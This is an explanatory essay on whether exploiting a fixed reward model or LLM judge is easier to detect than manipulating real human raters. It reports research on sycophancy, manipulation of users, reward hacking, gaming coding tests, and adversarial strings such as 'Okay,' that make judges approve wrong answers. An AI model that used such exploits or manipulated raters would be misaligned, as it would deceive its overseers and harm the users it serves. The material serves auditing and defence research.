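# Is Exploiting a Simulated Human Judge Easier to Detect than Manipulating a Real One?

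## What does it mean to exploit a modelled judge or to manipulate a real one?

AI developers train many of their systems to produce outputs that a judge rates highly. The judge may be a person or a program that predicts how a person would react. A system can learn to win high ratings without doing good work, either by manipulating the person or by exploiting the program's mistakes. A developer choosing between the two kinds of judge needs to know which failure is easier to detect.

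The *agent* is the AI system being judged. A *live human judge* is a person, such as a paid rater, a user or an expert, whose reaction to the agent is used as feedback or reward. A *fixed human model* is a program that predicts how a person would judge or react, and it stays the same whatever the agent does.

### How approval becomes reward

The best-known way of training on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow requests. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second program, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score well.

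In the usual version, the gap between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean even odds. If A scores one point higher, people should choose it in about 73 percent of comparisons, and if it scores two points higher, in about 88 percent. The developer trains the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the choices people actually made. The score therefore predicts approval, and the developer uses it as a proxy for what they really care about.

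Developers can also use the reactions of ordinary users. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

When an agent's reward depends on how a person reacts, the agent can gain by changing the person. *REALab* (2020) gives the example of a personal assistant whose user rates how satisfied they are. If the assistant gets the user addicted to games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up. The user might have objected at the outset, but their tastes have changed by the time they give those ratings.

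Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, made this point precise using diagrams in which arrows stand for causal influence. For a recommender system rewarded for clicks, one arrow runs from the posts it shows to the user's opinions, and another from those opinions to the clicks. They proved that, for an agent that makes a single decision, such a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. The user's opinions lie on such a path, so the recommender may have an incentive to influence them, for instance by stirring up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably.

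*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that an agent with an incentive to manipulate may not act on it. The agent may never find the behaviour that would earn reward. It can also learn to manipulate without planning to, because training strengthens whatever behaviour happened to earn reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls an agent's influence on how people train or update its reward "feedback tampering". *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) considers this especially worrying for agents that use language, because language is such a good way to sway human judgement.

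*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously weighs, with manipulation, which often works covertly or through emotional and cognitive weak spots. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes manipulation as influence that typically bypasses a person's rational capabilities, and treats covertness as common but not essential. Here, *manipulation* therefore means winning a real person's approval by bypassing or distorting their judgement. This definition leaves out intent, which some others include, because we can ask whether a conversation distorted someone's judgement without settling whether a program intends anything.

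### Replacing the person with a model

Everitt and colleagues also proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. The agent still gains by showing posts the user would like, but it gains nothing by altering the user, because changes in the user no longer affect the reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call this a "frozen preference model". *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) illustrates the same idea with an agent told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, which it cannot influence. If the agent is instead told to maximise what the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the figure itself.

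The remedy depends on the model staying fixed. Everitt and colleagues add that it must predict what the *original* user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts. If the developer builds the model from past user data, as is common, a change in how people react to recommendations also changes the model, according to *Discovering Agents* (2022). A company that refits its model every month on its latest customers therefore partly restores the path that the remedy was meant to remove.

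A fixed model of the judge removes the agent's incentive to influence the real one, but the agent can still influence people as a side effect. In a simulated recommender system whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw, Farquhar and colleagues found that removing the incentive to shift users' preferences slowed the drift but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

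Fixed human models now come in three main forms. The oldest, the reward model, returns only a number. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs in place of a person. It scores them against criteria that people have set, as *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes. It can also write a critique, which *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) counts as a gain in interpretability. An LLM judge stays fixed only as long as the developer doesn't change its weights or instructions. In some set-ups, a model grades its own answers as it learns, so the judge changes along with the agent.

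A *user simulator* is a language model that plays the user in a conversation, and sometimes rates the agent too. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built one from logs of real conversations with ChatGPT. Before each new message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the last reply, including a mark from 1 to 5 that can serve directly as the reward. The logs held no such assessments, so the researchers had another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, infer what each user had probably thought, and trained the simulator on those inferences. On 909 conversations that real people had rated, the simulator's marks correlated with theirs at about 0.4, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This was better than simulators that were only prompted, but it leaves a lot of room for mistakes.

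Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined such mistakes in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* by having 451 people and 31 simulators work through the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of resemblance to people, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. Simulated customers were too cooperative and rarely showed frustration. The researchers also looked closely at GPT-5.1 as a rater and found that it overrated the agent by 18 percent of the scale overall, although it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

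Replacing a real judge with a fixed human model stops the agent from influencing the judge but leaves the judge's errors in place. An *exploit* is an output that the fixed model scores highly even though it does not give people what they want.

### The savings-plan assistant

Suppose a company runs an assistant that recommends savings plans. Ruth has $10,000 to put away for twenty years, and the company offers two plans that hold the same investments. One charges 0.3 percent a year and the other 1.5 percent. If the investments grow by 5 percent a year before charges, the cheap plan leaves Ruth with about $25,000 and the expensive one with about $20,000, so she should take the cheap one. The assistant's reward is a rating of one to five stars, given either by customers or by a frozen model of a customer. The assistant recommends the expensive plan and gets five stars.

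If Ruth gave the rating herself, the assistant may have manipulated her. Over several weeks of chat, it has told her stories about people who hesitated and retired poor, and hinted that only timid savers worry about charges. Ruth becomes anxious, stops comparing the plans, signs up for the expensive one, and gives the recommendation five stars out of relief. Before the chats, she would have given it one star.

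If the stars came from the model, the assistant may have found a quirk in it. Suppose the model's score rises whenever a letter contains the words "as you rightly asked". The assistant ends up writing the phrase nine times on a page, and the model gives the letter five stars, though Ruth would find it absurd. The rating is a *model-only error*, a mistake by the fixed human model that a real person, shown the same output, would not make.

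Or the assistant may have written a tidy letter that states the 1.5 percent charge openly, next to a chart of a rising balance. The model gives it five stars, and Ruth would too, because 1.5 percent sounds small and she does not work out that the difference in charges will cost her about $5,000. This is a *shared error*, one that both the model and real people make. A model that learns from the ratings of people like Ruth can pick up their blind spots along with their good sense. Users have such blind spots partly because they often rate a reply before its bad effects show and cannot see everything a chatbot does. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this point in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they trained language models on simulated user feedback.

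The tidy letter also shows how similar the two failures can be. An assistant that answers to real customers could learn to write it too, and if the chart works by distracting Ruth from the charge, the letter starts to become manipulation. I doubt anyone can draw a sharp line between the two.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from procedures for evaluating it, such as approval or what looks good at a glance. A model of human judgement is one of these procedures, however accurate it is (Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this makes independent audits harder). A model-only error is a mismatch between the model and people's approval, so a better model would remove it. A shared error is a mismatch between people's approval and what they want, and a perfect model of Ruth would reproduce it.

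### What "detect" can mean

Detecting a failure can mean noticing that something is wrong, confirming it, finding the cause, or doing all of this before anyone gets hurt. The comparison between Ruth and the model can have a different result for each meaning.

Noticing requires a *trace*, which is any sign that a judgement went wrong, such as a complaint, a low rating, regret or an odd training curve. Ruth may come to regret her plan and ring the company. The model won't complain, but its scores may climb suspiciously fast during training.

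The exploit is easy to confirm in the letter with the repeated phrase. The company can run a *spot check*, in which real people review a sample of the outputs that the model approved, and Ruth's one-star rating is enough evidence. The tidy letter would pass the same check, so somebody has to calculate the charges to expose it. To confirm that the assistant manipulated Ruth, the company has to find out what she would have thought without those weeks of chat, which is harder than finding out whether she likes her plan.

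Finding the cause requires a *paired test*, in which the same judge, in the same state, scores two versions of an output that differ in one feature, such as the letter with and without "as you rightly asked". The frozen model is in the same state both times, but Ruth remembers the first version when she reads the second.

With a modelled judge, the company can catch exploitation before it harms customers, but only until it puts the trained assistant in front of them. The model can give five stars to a thousand bad letters before any customer reads one, whereas a manipulated customer has already come to some harm by the time there is anything to find.

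The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how far apart these achievements can be. It made the model markedly more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Before release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But formal evaluations generally looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the model, so nobody confirmed the problem and OpenAI released the update. It began withdrawing it three days later. When OpenAI published its account of the cause, it could still say only that several changes, including the thumbs-up signal, had probably combined to weaken the reward that had been holding sycophancy in check.

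Manipulation changes a person, but exploiting a frozen model leaves the model as it was. This is also true of a user simulator. Its replies depend on the conversation so far, so a simulated Ruth can seem to grow anxious from one message to the next, but the anxiety disappears when the program is restarted. An investigator studying a frozen model therefore has only the letters and the gap between their scores and their worth. With the real Ruth, the investigator could also compare her current views with those she held before the chats, if somebody wrote the earlier ones down.

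## What can an auditor do with a fixed judge that cannot be done with a person?

Suppose the savings company notices that its assistant keeps recommending the expensive plan, and asks an auditor to find out why those letters earned five stars. If a frozen model awarded the stars, the auditor can give it the same letter again. If Ruth awarded them, the auditor can ask her why, but she no longer judges the letter as she did then, because she has since bought the plan, thought about it and perhaps argued about it at home.

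### Replay

*Replay* means running an old judgement again. For this, the company has to store the exact version of the model, its instructions, the assistant's letter, any conversation that came before the letter, and the score. Language models often pick their words partly at random, so the company also stores the *seed*, the number the computer uses to generate those random picks. Months later, an auditor can load all of this, run the judge and compare the new score with the old one. If the scores match, the auditor can start to experiment. If they differ, either the judge has some randomness that the seed doesn't control or somebody has changed the judge without recording it.

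A reward model is the simplest judge to replay because it calculates its score without randomness. A user simulator is harder to replay but lets the auditor do more. Nobody can rerun the real Ruth's weeks of chat, but the auditor can restart the simulated Ruth just before the assistant first hinted that only timid savers worry about charges, replace the hint with a plain remark, and let the conversation continue.

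Companies log live judgements too. An auditor can reread Ruth's chats, look up her ratings, or ask somebody else to judge the same letter, and that may be enough to spot an obvious lie. But the log holds only the judgement Ruth gave, and the auditor can't get another from her as she was that evening.

### What earned the stars?

Suppose the letter opens with "You clearly have a better head for money than most people." The auditor runs a paired test to learn whether the flattery helped. The model gives the letter 4.8 stars with the sentence and 3.1 without it. The plan, the chart and the charge were the same in both versions, so the sentence caused the 1.7-star difference.

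Deleting the flattering sentence doesn't fully isolate the effect of flattery, because it also shortens the letter, and many judges give longer letters higher scores. A careful auditor therefore replaces the flattery with a neutral sentence of the same length. If the chart and a bulleted list also look suspicious, the auditor can score all eight combinations of the three features to see, for example, whether flattery raises the score only when the chart is present.

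Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran paired tests of how four reward models and three LLM judges respond to length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to add more of it. Because rewriting can change other things too, they then had the model rewrite the result to remove the feature, and compared the two rewritten versions. Any quirks of the rewriting model should appear in both and largely cancel out.

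Three people also judged each pair, with 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority decided. The LLM judges picked the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people picked it about half the time. The reward models picked the flattering version about as often as people did, but they picked the versions with jargon or vagueness much more often than people did.

The experiment needed human participants because a paired test on a model shows only that a sentence raised the model's score. If people don't respond to the sentence, the auditor has found an error specific to the model. If they respond just as strongly, the model may have predicted them correctly, and the auditor has to decide whether the sentence should sway customers.

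An auditor can sometimes expose an error that the model shares with customers without asking any customers. For example, the auditor can take the tidy letter that openly states the 1.5 percent charge and change only the plan it recommends, to the one that charges 0.3 percent. If the model gives both letters five stars, its score doesn't reflect a difference worth about $5,000 to Ruth. Customers might well do the same, in which case a survey would not reveal the problem. The auditor must already know that charges matter, so this test won't find exploits that nobody suspects.

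### How many people would it take?

People can compare two letters side by side, as they did for Bharadwaj and colleagues, but then the flattering sentence stands out as the only difference, and a real customer never sees the two letters together. Nobody can judge the same letter twice as if for the first time, so experimenters split people at random into two groups, show each group one version, and compare the average ratings.

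Some people are generous with stars and others aren't, so two groups will differ a little even if they read the same letter. Experimenters express the effect they are looking for as *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread. With *n* people in each group, chance typically moves the difference by about √(2/n) standard deviations. By the usual convention, an effect counts as real if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5 percent of the time. To meet that standard, the difference has to reach 1.96 times the typical chance movement. For an 80 percent probability of getting there, the true effect has to lie a further 0.84 times that movement higher. So d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which rearranges to

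n ≈ 15.7 / d²

people in each group. If customers' ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the company needs about 63 people per group to detect an effect of half a star. For an effect of a tenth of a star, it needs about 1,570 per group, or 3,140 in all. With a deterministic model, one that always gives the same score to the same input, a single pair of scores is enough for an effect of any size.

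Real experiments often have far fewer participants than this. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that warns people about manipulative chatbots on 150 volunteers in five groups of 30. With groups of that size, the formula gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least 0.72 standard deviations. They warn that their design cannot reliably detect the small effects typical of research on correcting misinformation.

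This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of a fixed judge. One pair of scores shows the effect of flattery in only one letter, but a company will want to know about its letters in general, which is why Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 pairs per feature. Experimenters can also learn more from each volunteer by showing them twenty different letters, ten with flattery and ten without. This works better for testing a single sentence than weeks of chat, because a customer who has become anxious about retirement will still be anxious when the next test begins.

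### Keeping every exploit as a test

Programmers who fix a bug usually keep a test for it and run all their old tests whenever they change the program, a practice called *regression testing*. A company can test its judge the same way. Once an auditor finds that "as you rightly asked" raises the score, the company stores the pair of letters with the result it wants, such as a difference in score of less than a tenth of a star. Every new version of the judge then has to pass that test and all the earlier ones before the company uses it to train an assistant.

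Old exploits do return or persist. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a test of five reward models for sycophancy, a bias documented years before. All five still favoured answers that agreed with the user, although the four newer models did much better than the oldest. A company without a stored test might have assumed that the newer models no longer had the problem.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained reward models on such pairs, marking the version with the exaggerated feature as worse. After training, the models disagreed with the majority of people in 32.5 percent of comparisons, down from 39.4 percent, and did about as well as before on a general test of reward models. A company that does this should keep some pairs out of the training for testing. Otherwise the judge may learn only the letters it was trained on and pass the test while still rewarding flattery elsewhere.

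A judge that passes the old tests can still be exploited in new ways, and repairing it can even encourage this. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting a judge for one bias can redirect training towards another. If the company removes its judge's bias towards long letters, training will most likely turn to flattery and a confident tone instead. A repair can also overcorrect. The same paper cites two methods of correcting for length that more than doubled the judge's failure rate on questions where people prefer the longer answer. The stored tests should therefore include cases where the suspicious feature deserves a high rating, such as a letter that is long because it explains the charges.

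The company can't do quite the same with customers. It can warn Ruth about flattery, but the warning won't carry over to the next customer, and the company would have to recruit a new group each time it wanted to check whether customers still fell for the same sentence.

### When the same judge changes its verdict

Many LLM judges are less repeatable than a reward model. Their repeatability depends heavily on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges repeated their verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70 percent at temperature one.

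LLM judges often give different verdicts on the same answer even at temperature zero, which should remove all randomness. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, fixed the versions of four LLM judges, set their temperature to zero, and had each judge the same answers ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13 percent of its verdicts on one set of questions, while the least stable judge changed almost 10 percent. The main judge in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5 percent. Most of its verdicts stayed the same every time, but where a verdict varied at all, it flipped about 40 percent of the time.

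Ayyagari did not establish the cause but suspects the way cloud companies run these models. Computers round their numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A busy server groups requests differently at different times, which can change the order, and occasionally the changed digits alter the result when two options are nearly tied. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, so other set-ups may be more or less stable. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three other judges marked Thai bar-exam essays three times at temperature zero. On a scale where 1 means a judge's marks agreed perfectly across the three rounds, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998 and GPT-5.4 Pro only 0.877.

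The remedy is to run the judge several times. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) includes a method for calculating the number from how often a judge's verdict changes. The formula for groups of people also gives a rough estimate if runs are counted in place of people. If the flattering sentence shifts the score by as much as the score typically varies between runs, d is 1 and about 16 runs of each version are enough. That is far more than one pair, but much less work than recruiting 3,140 customers.

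A whole simulated conversation varies more than a single verdict, because one different reply can change everything that follows. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, gave their simulated users fixed objectives at certain points, such as mentioning an approaching deadline in the third message. When they repeated the conversations, coverage of the objectives differed 6.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.9 percent without the fixed points. They also tested whether telling the simulated user to provoke a failure made failures easier to find. The failure rate rose from 35.9 to 39.8 percent, but with 48 scenarios, three assistants and three repetitions, the researchers could not rule out that the instruction had no effect or was slightly counterproductive. Auditors of simulated conversations can therefore have too small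 a sample to detect an effect, just as experimenters who work with people can.

Repeating a test helps only with random variation. A judge that always favours the first of two answers will do so in every run, but the auditor can detect this by swapping the order. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes LLM judges as "precise about scores that are wrong". Most of the essay-marking judges it covers were so consistent that one run was enough, but each persistently marked too harshly or too generously. The best judge's error was smaller than the usual gap between two trained human raters on only one of four sets of essays. If the frozen customer gives the flattering letter 4.8 stars a thousand times in a row, the auditor learns a great deal about the model but still doesn't know what Ruth would think.

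Replay also requires the judge to still be available. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but the cloud platform retired the older one during the study. If a complaint arrives two years later, a company that rents its judge could still have every letter and score but no longer be able to run the model that scored them. Keeping a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, avoids this problem, but providers of commercial models rarely hand them over.

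### The experiment on r/changemyview

Auditors can also run tests on a simulated person that they should not run on a real one. For example, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum whose members post an opinion and award a point to anyone who changes it. Over roughly four months, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Members did not know they were arguing with a machine or taking part in a study.

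Some accounts invented a past. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and another that spoke "as a Black man" while criticising Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second language model guessed a member's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts, so that the reply could be tailored to them. That model's instructions, published in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, said that it need not worry about ethics and falsely stated that the members had given informed consent.

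The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned AI-generated comments. Its advice was not binding. The researchers argued that people would react realistically only if they were unaware of the experiment, as The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports. Their argument was scientifically reasonable, since people who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may well be on guard. But it implies that the most realistic test of manipulation requires experimenters to manipulate people. Researchers who recruit consenting volunteers avoid this but lose some realism.

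After the experiment ended, the researchers told the forum's moderators about it, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The university at first defended the project, telling the moderators that it had yielded important insights and that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. But its ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, according to the moderators' account in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. One researcher told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

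The researchers then decided not to publish, so outsiders will probably never be able to properly check their preliminary finding that personalised comments earned far more points than almost all human commenters did. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* points out that the experiment did not control for bots, trolls or deleted posts. Some of the users whom the AI accounts persuaded may have been AI accounts too.

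The moderators contrasted the study with one by OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. OpenAI could repeat its test on each new model without deceiving any members. The Zurich team could run its experiment only once, and doing so lost researchers much of the forum's goodwill.

### Simulated victims

Some questions would be indefensible to test on real people, such as whether a chatbot makes a suicidal teenager worse. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 documented cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They varied the age, gender and income of the person in each case to produce 2,160 scenarios. In 157,054 exchanges, four language models replied to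 simulated users whose symptoms worsened in stages, following clinical descriptions of how such conditions develop. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged that about 37 percent of the replies it classified made further harm more likely.

No ethics committee would have allowed 2,160 trials like these with real patients, and any developer can rerun the scenarios on its next model. The 37 percent figure has limits, though. The researchers designed the conversations to make the simulated users get worse, so their decline doesn't show how the replies affected them. GPT-5-mini also judged each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, so it could miss that a reply that looks kind on its own was the tenth in a row to feed a delusion.

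Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested a much wider range of behaviour in ImpactBench. Ten language models had 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults, and an LLM judge checked each conversation for one helpful or harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a user to spend too much time with the chatbot. The models avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1 percent of the conversations that tested for one. Human experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the LLM judge in 83.3 percent of cases.

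In another check, experts rated 81 percent of the simulated users somewhat or very realistic, but judged that 71 percent put significant or extreme pressure on the assistant. The researchers had designed them to probe for failures, so the results show what a persistent user can provoke, and ordinary users may meet these behaviours less often. The scores also don't measure harm to real people, because the users were simulated.

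Simulations also make it easier to test a detector, because the experimenters know which assistants are manipulative. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) told some assistants to steer simulated users towards bad decisions and others to behave well, then used a language model to identify the manipulative ones from the conversations. It almost never flagged a well-behaved assistant, but it missed 73 percent of the manipulative ones. When the researchers asked for a score from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, and treated even low scores as suspicious, it missed 20 percent. Calculating either miss rate for a log of real customers' chats would require first finding all the manipulation by some other means.

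However, the assistants in that study manipulated people because the researchers had told them to. An assistant that has drifted into manipulation through training may be harder to recognise. Simulated users may also react unrealistically. If they are as cooperative as the simulated customers that Zhou and colleagues studied, a test could miss an assistant that wears down people who try to say no.

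### Is nobody harmed?

Testing on a frozen model protects people only until the company releases the assistant. If the tidy letter has passed the test, a thousand customers who take the expensive plan on the same terms as Ruth will end up about $5 million worse off in total. The testing will have delayed the harm and may have multiplied it, because the good scores made the company confident enough to release the assistant widely.

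Suppose an assistant has a harmful habit that a live trial with 200 customers would miss one time in ten and a simulated trial would miss three times in ten. The habit harms everyone who uses the assistant, and the company plans to release it to 100,000 people if the trial finds nothing. The live trial would harm its 200 participants, plus 10,000 people on average after release. The simulated trial would harm nobody while it runs, but 30,000 people on average after release. If both trials missed the habit equally often, the simulated one would harm 200 fewer people. With a large release, even a small difference in how often the trials miss the habit outweighs that benefit. The company can also run the simulated trial first and invite real customers only once the assistant has passed it.

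A stranger objection is that the simulated people might matter morally. Kumar and Garrabrant raise it as "mind crime", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the improper treatment of computations that have moral standing, for example because they can feel pain. If such computations are possible, modelling people is more likely to create one than modelling, say, the weather, because a program that models humans may come to share whatever gives humans moral standing.

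If that is right, the features that make simulations useful to an auditor also create a problem. A more lifelike simulated patient gives a better test, but it is also more likely to share what matters morally about a real patient. Replay would make the problem worse, because a company that uses a simulated suicidal teenager as a regression test would put that teenager through the same crisis with every new version of its assistant.

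The people on r/changemyview certainly had feelings about what was done to them, but whether a simulated judge has any depends largely on whether a program has to feel distress in order to predict it. A novelist can write a convincing suicide note without being suicidal, and a reward model that turns a letter into a single number seems unlikely to have feelings about it. A user simulator that writes a frightened person's private thoughts throughout a long conversation is somewhat more likely to have feelings, though writing such thoughts may still be closer to the novelist's work than to being frightened. Kumar and Garrabrant do not present their arguments as decisive, and they acknowledge that this one relies heavily on the claim that modelling human preferences makes a system more likely to simulate something human-like.

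## Can offline red-teaming find the exploits before the agent does?

A paired test checks only a feature that somebody already suspects. To find other exploits, the company can attack its own frozen model before it trains the assistant, a practice called *red-teaming*. A program generates thousands of candidate letters and the model scores them. The auditor then looks for bad letters among those with high scores, without having to show any to customers.

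### Scoring every possible answer

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model's vocabulary contained between about 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, including emoji and scraps of computer code.

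The models' scores differed a good deal. One gave its highest score to "LOVE" and also scored "sonder" highly, a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Another model from the same developer gave its highest score to "freedom". Both ranked words for some minority groups near the bottom, among slurs or broken code, perhaps because the words for these groups often appear in answers that raters reject. Most of the models also gave higher scores to more common words, though how common a word is has little to do with whether it names something great.

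The researchers compared the models' rankings with 1.8 million choices that visitors to a website had made about which of two things ranks higher. The models' rankings correlated with the visitors' at 0.29 on average and with one another's at 0.55, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th of roughly 7,500 items, while the models' average rank for it was about 6,600th. The visitors were not a representative sample and also saw pictures, so the models' errors explain only part of the gap. One model ranked "Sports bra" first, which an auditor would probably not have thought to test for. An exhaustive search can find such preferences without anyone having to think of them beforehand.

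Exhaustive search is impractical for answers longer than two tokens, and a letter about savings plans has several hundred. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion two-token answers and 2 quadrillion three-token answers. At a million scores a second, scoring every one-token answer takes a fraction of a second, every two-token answer about four and a half hours, and every three-token answer 66 years.

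For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a gradient search, which uses the model's weights to calculate which token to swap to raise the score, makes the swap and repeats. In the model that had scored "LOVE" at 4.6, the search found that "** LIFE." scored 9.4. Longer results included phrases such as "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A gradient search can miss higher-scoring answers, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no exploits. It also tends to produce gibberish that an assistant would hardly ever write during training.

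### Strings that an agent might write

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) restricted its search to plausible text. Its judges compare a solution to a maths problem with a reference answer and reply yes or no. The search uses a judge's own language model to find the tokens most likely to come next in a solution, builds strings of up to seven tokens from them, and keeps the strings that turn a "no" into a "yes". Li, Wu and Liu call these strings control tokens.

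Some judges failed badly when a string replaced the whole solution. With the single word "Okay," as the string, Qwen3-30B approved 50 to 87 percent of wrong answers, depending on the problem set. A more realistic test kept the wrong solution and added a string to it. In that test, Omni-Judge, a specialised maths judge, approved 58.1 percent of wrong answers on average, and a small Llama model approved 27.5 percent. Judges from the Qwen and Gemma families approved at most 23 percent.

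Master-RM, whose developers had trained it to reject ten known "master key" strings, approved none. A similar judge without this training also approved none. When the strings replaced the whole solution, at least one of them fooled each judge on roughly 2 to 11 percent of the wrong answers. The training may therefore explain little of Master-RM's resistance, which weakens the case that such patches generalise.

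Li and colleagues tested patches more directly. They trained Omni-Judge to reject 265 strings they had found using models of its own family, then attacked it with strings found using other families. The new strings worked 30.4 percent of the time before the patch and 32.3 percent after it. When they sorted the same 265 strings into nine kinds of trick and trained equally on each kind, the rate fell to 10.0 percent. The choice of examples mattered even more in small patches. Ten strings that covered all nine kinds brought the rate down to 4.0 percent, whereas the ten that had fooled the judge most often raised it to 98.2 percent.

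A company that patches its frozen customer with fifty variations on "as you rightly asked" could therefore make the judge no safer, or even less safe, against other exploits. Collecting a few examples of every kind of exploit would work better, but the company can only do this for the kinds it has found.

### Training an adversary

A search for exploits can also be trained on its successes. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two programs against each other on a frozen reward model. The first, the *hacker*, is a language model rewarded for answers that score highly and get past the second, a detector called the *auditor*. The detector estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good from the numbers that the reward model computes just before it produces a score.

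To learn this, the detector needs examples of good answers and of exploits. The good ones come from people's original choices. Finding exploits is harder, because the hacker sometimes earns a high score by writing a good answer. The researchers therefore compare each of the hacker's answers with one that people preferred and one that they rejected, and calculate

S = (1 − C) × G

G is the hacker's score minus the preferred answer's score, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C compares how the hacker's answer and the preferred answer each differ from the rejected one in the reward model's internal representations. It is 1 if the two differences point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

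Suppose the model gives 4 stars to a letter people preferred, 2 to one they rejected, and 5 to the hacker's letter. G is then 0.5. If C is 0.9, the hacker's letter seems to have improved in the usual way, and S is only 0.05. If C is 0.2, the letter got its extra star in some unusual way, S is 0.4, and the letter is more likely to become an example of an exploit.

The hacker keeps searching for ways past the detector, and the researchers keep updating the detector on the tricks that got through, including old ones so that it still catches them. They then freeze the detector and use it to train an ordinary assistant. The assistant's reward is the reward model's score multiplied by the square or cube of the detector's estimate. With the square, an answer with an estimate of 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its score, and one with an estimate of 0.21 keeps 4 percent.

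Beigi and colleagues tried this in three scenarios. In the first, the assistant could please users by abandoning a correct answer when they disagreed. In the second, it could pad its summaries. In the third, it wrote programs and could game the tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of their three language models. The column on the retrained reward model shows the results when the researchers used the hacker's exploits to patch the reward model and did not use the detector.

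| Measure | Before training on rewards | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The detector removed almost all of the extra sycophancy and most of the padding, while the assistant stayed about as helpful as it was after ordinary training. The detector was less successful with programs, where gaming remained almost five times as common as before training.

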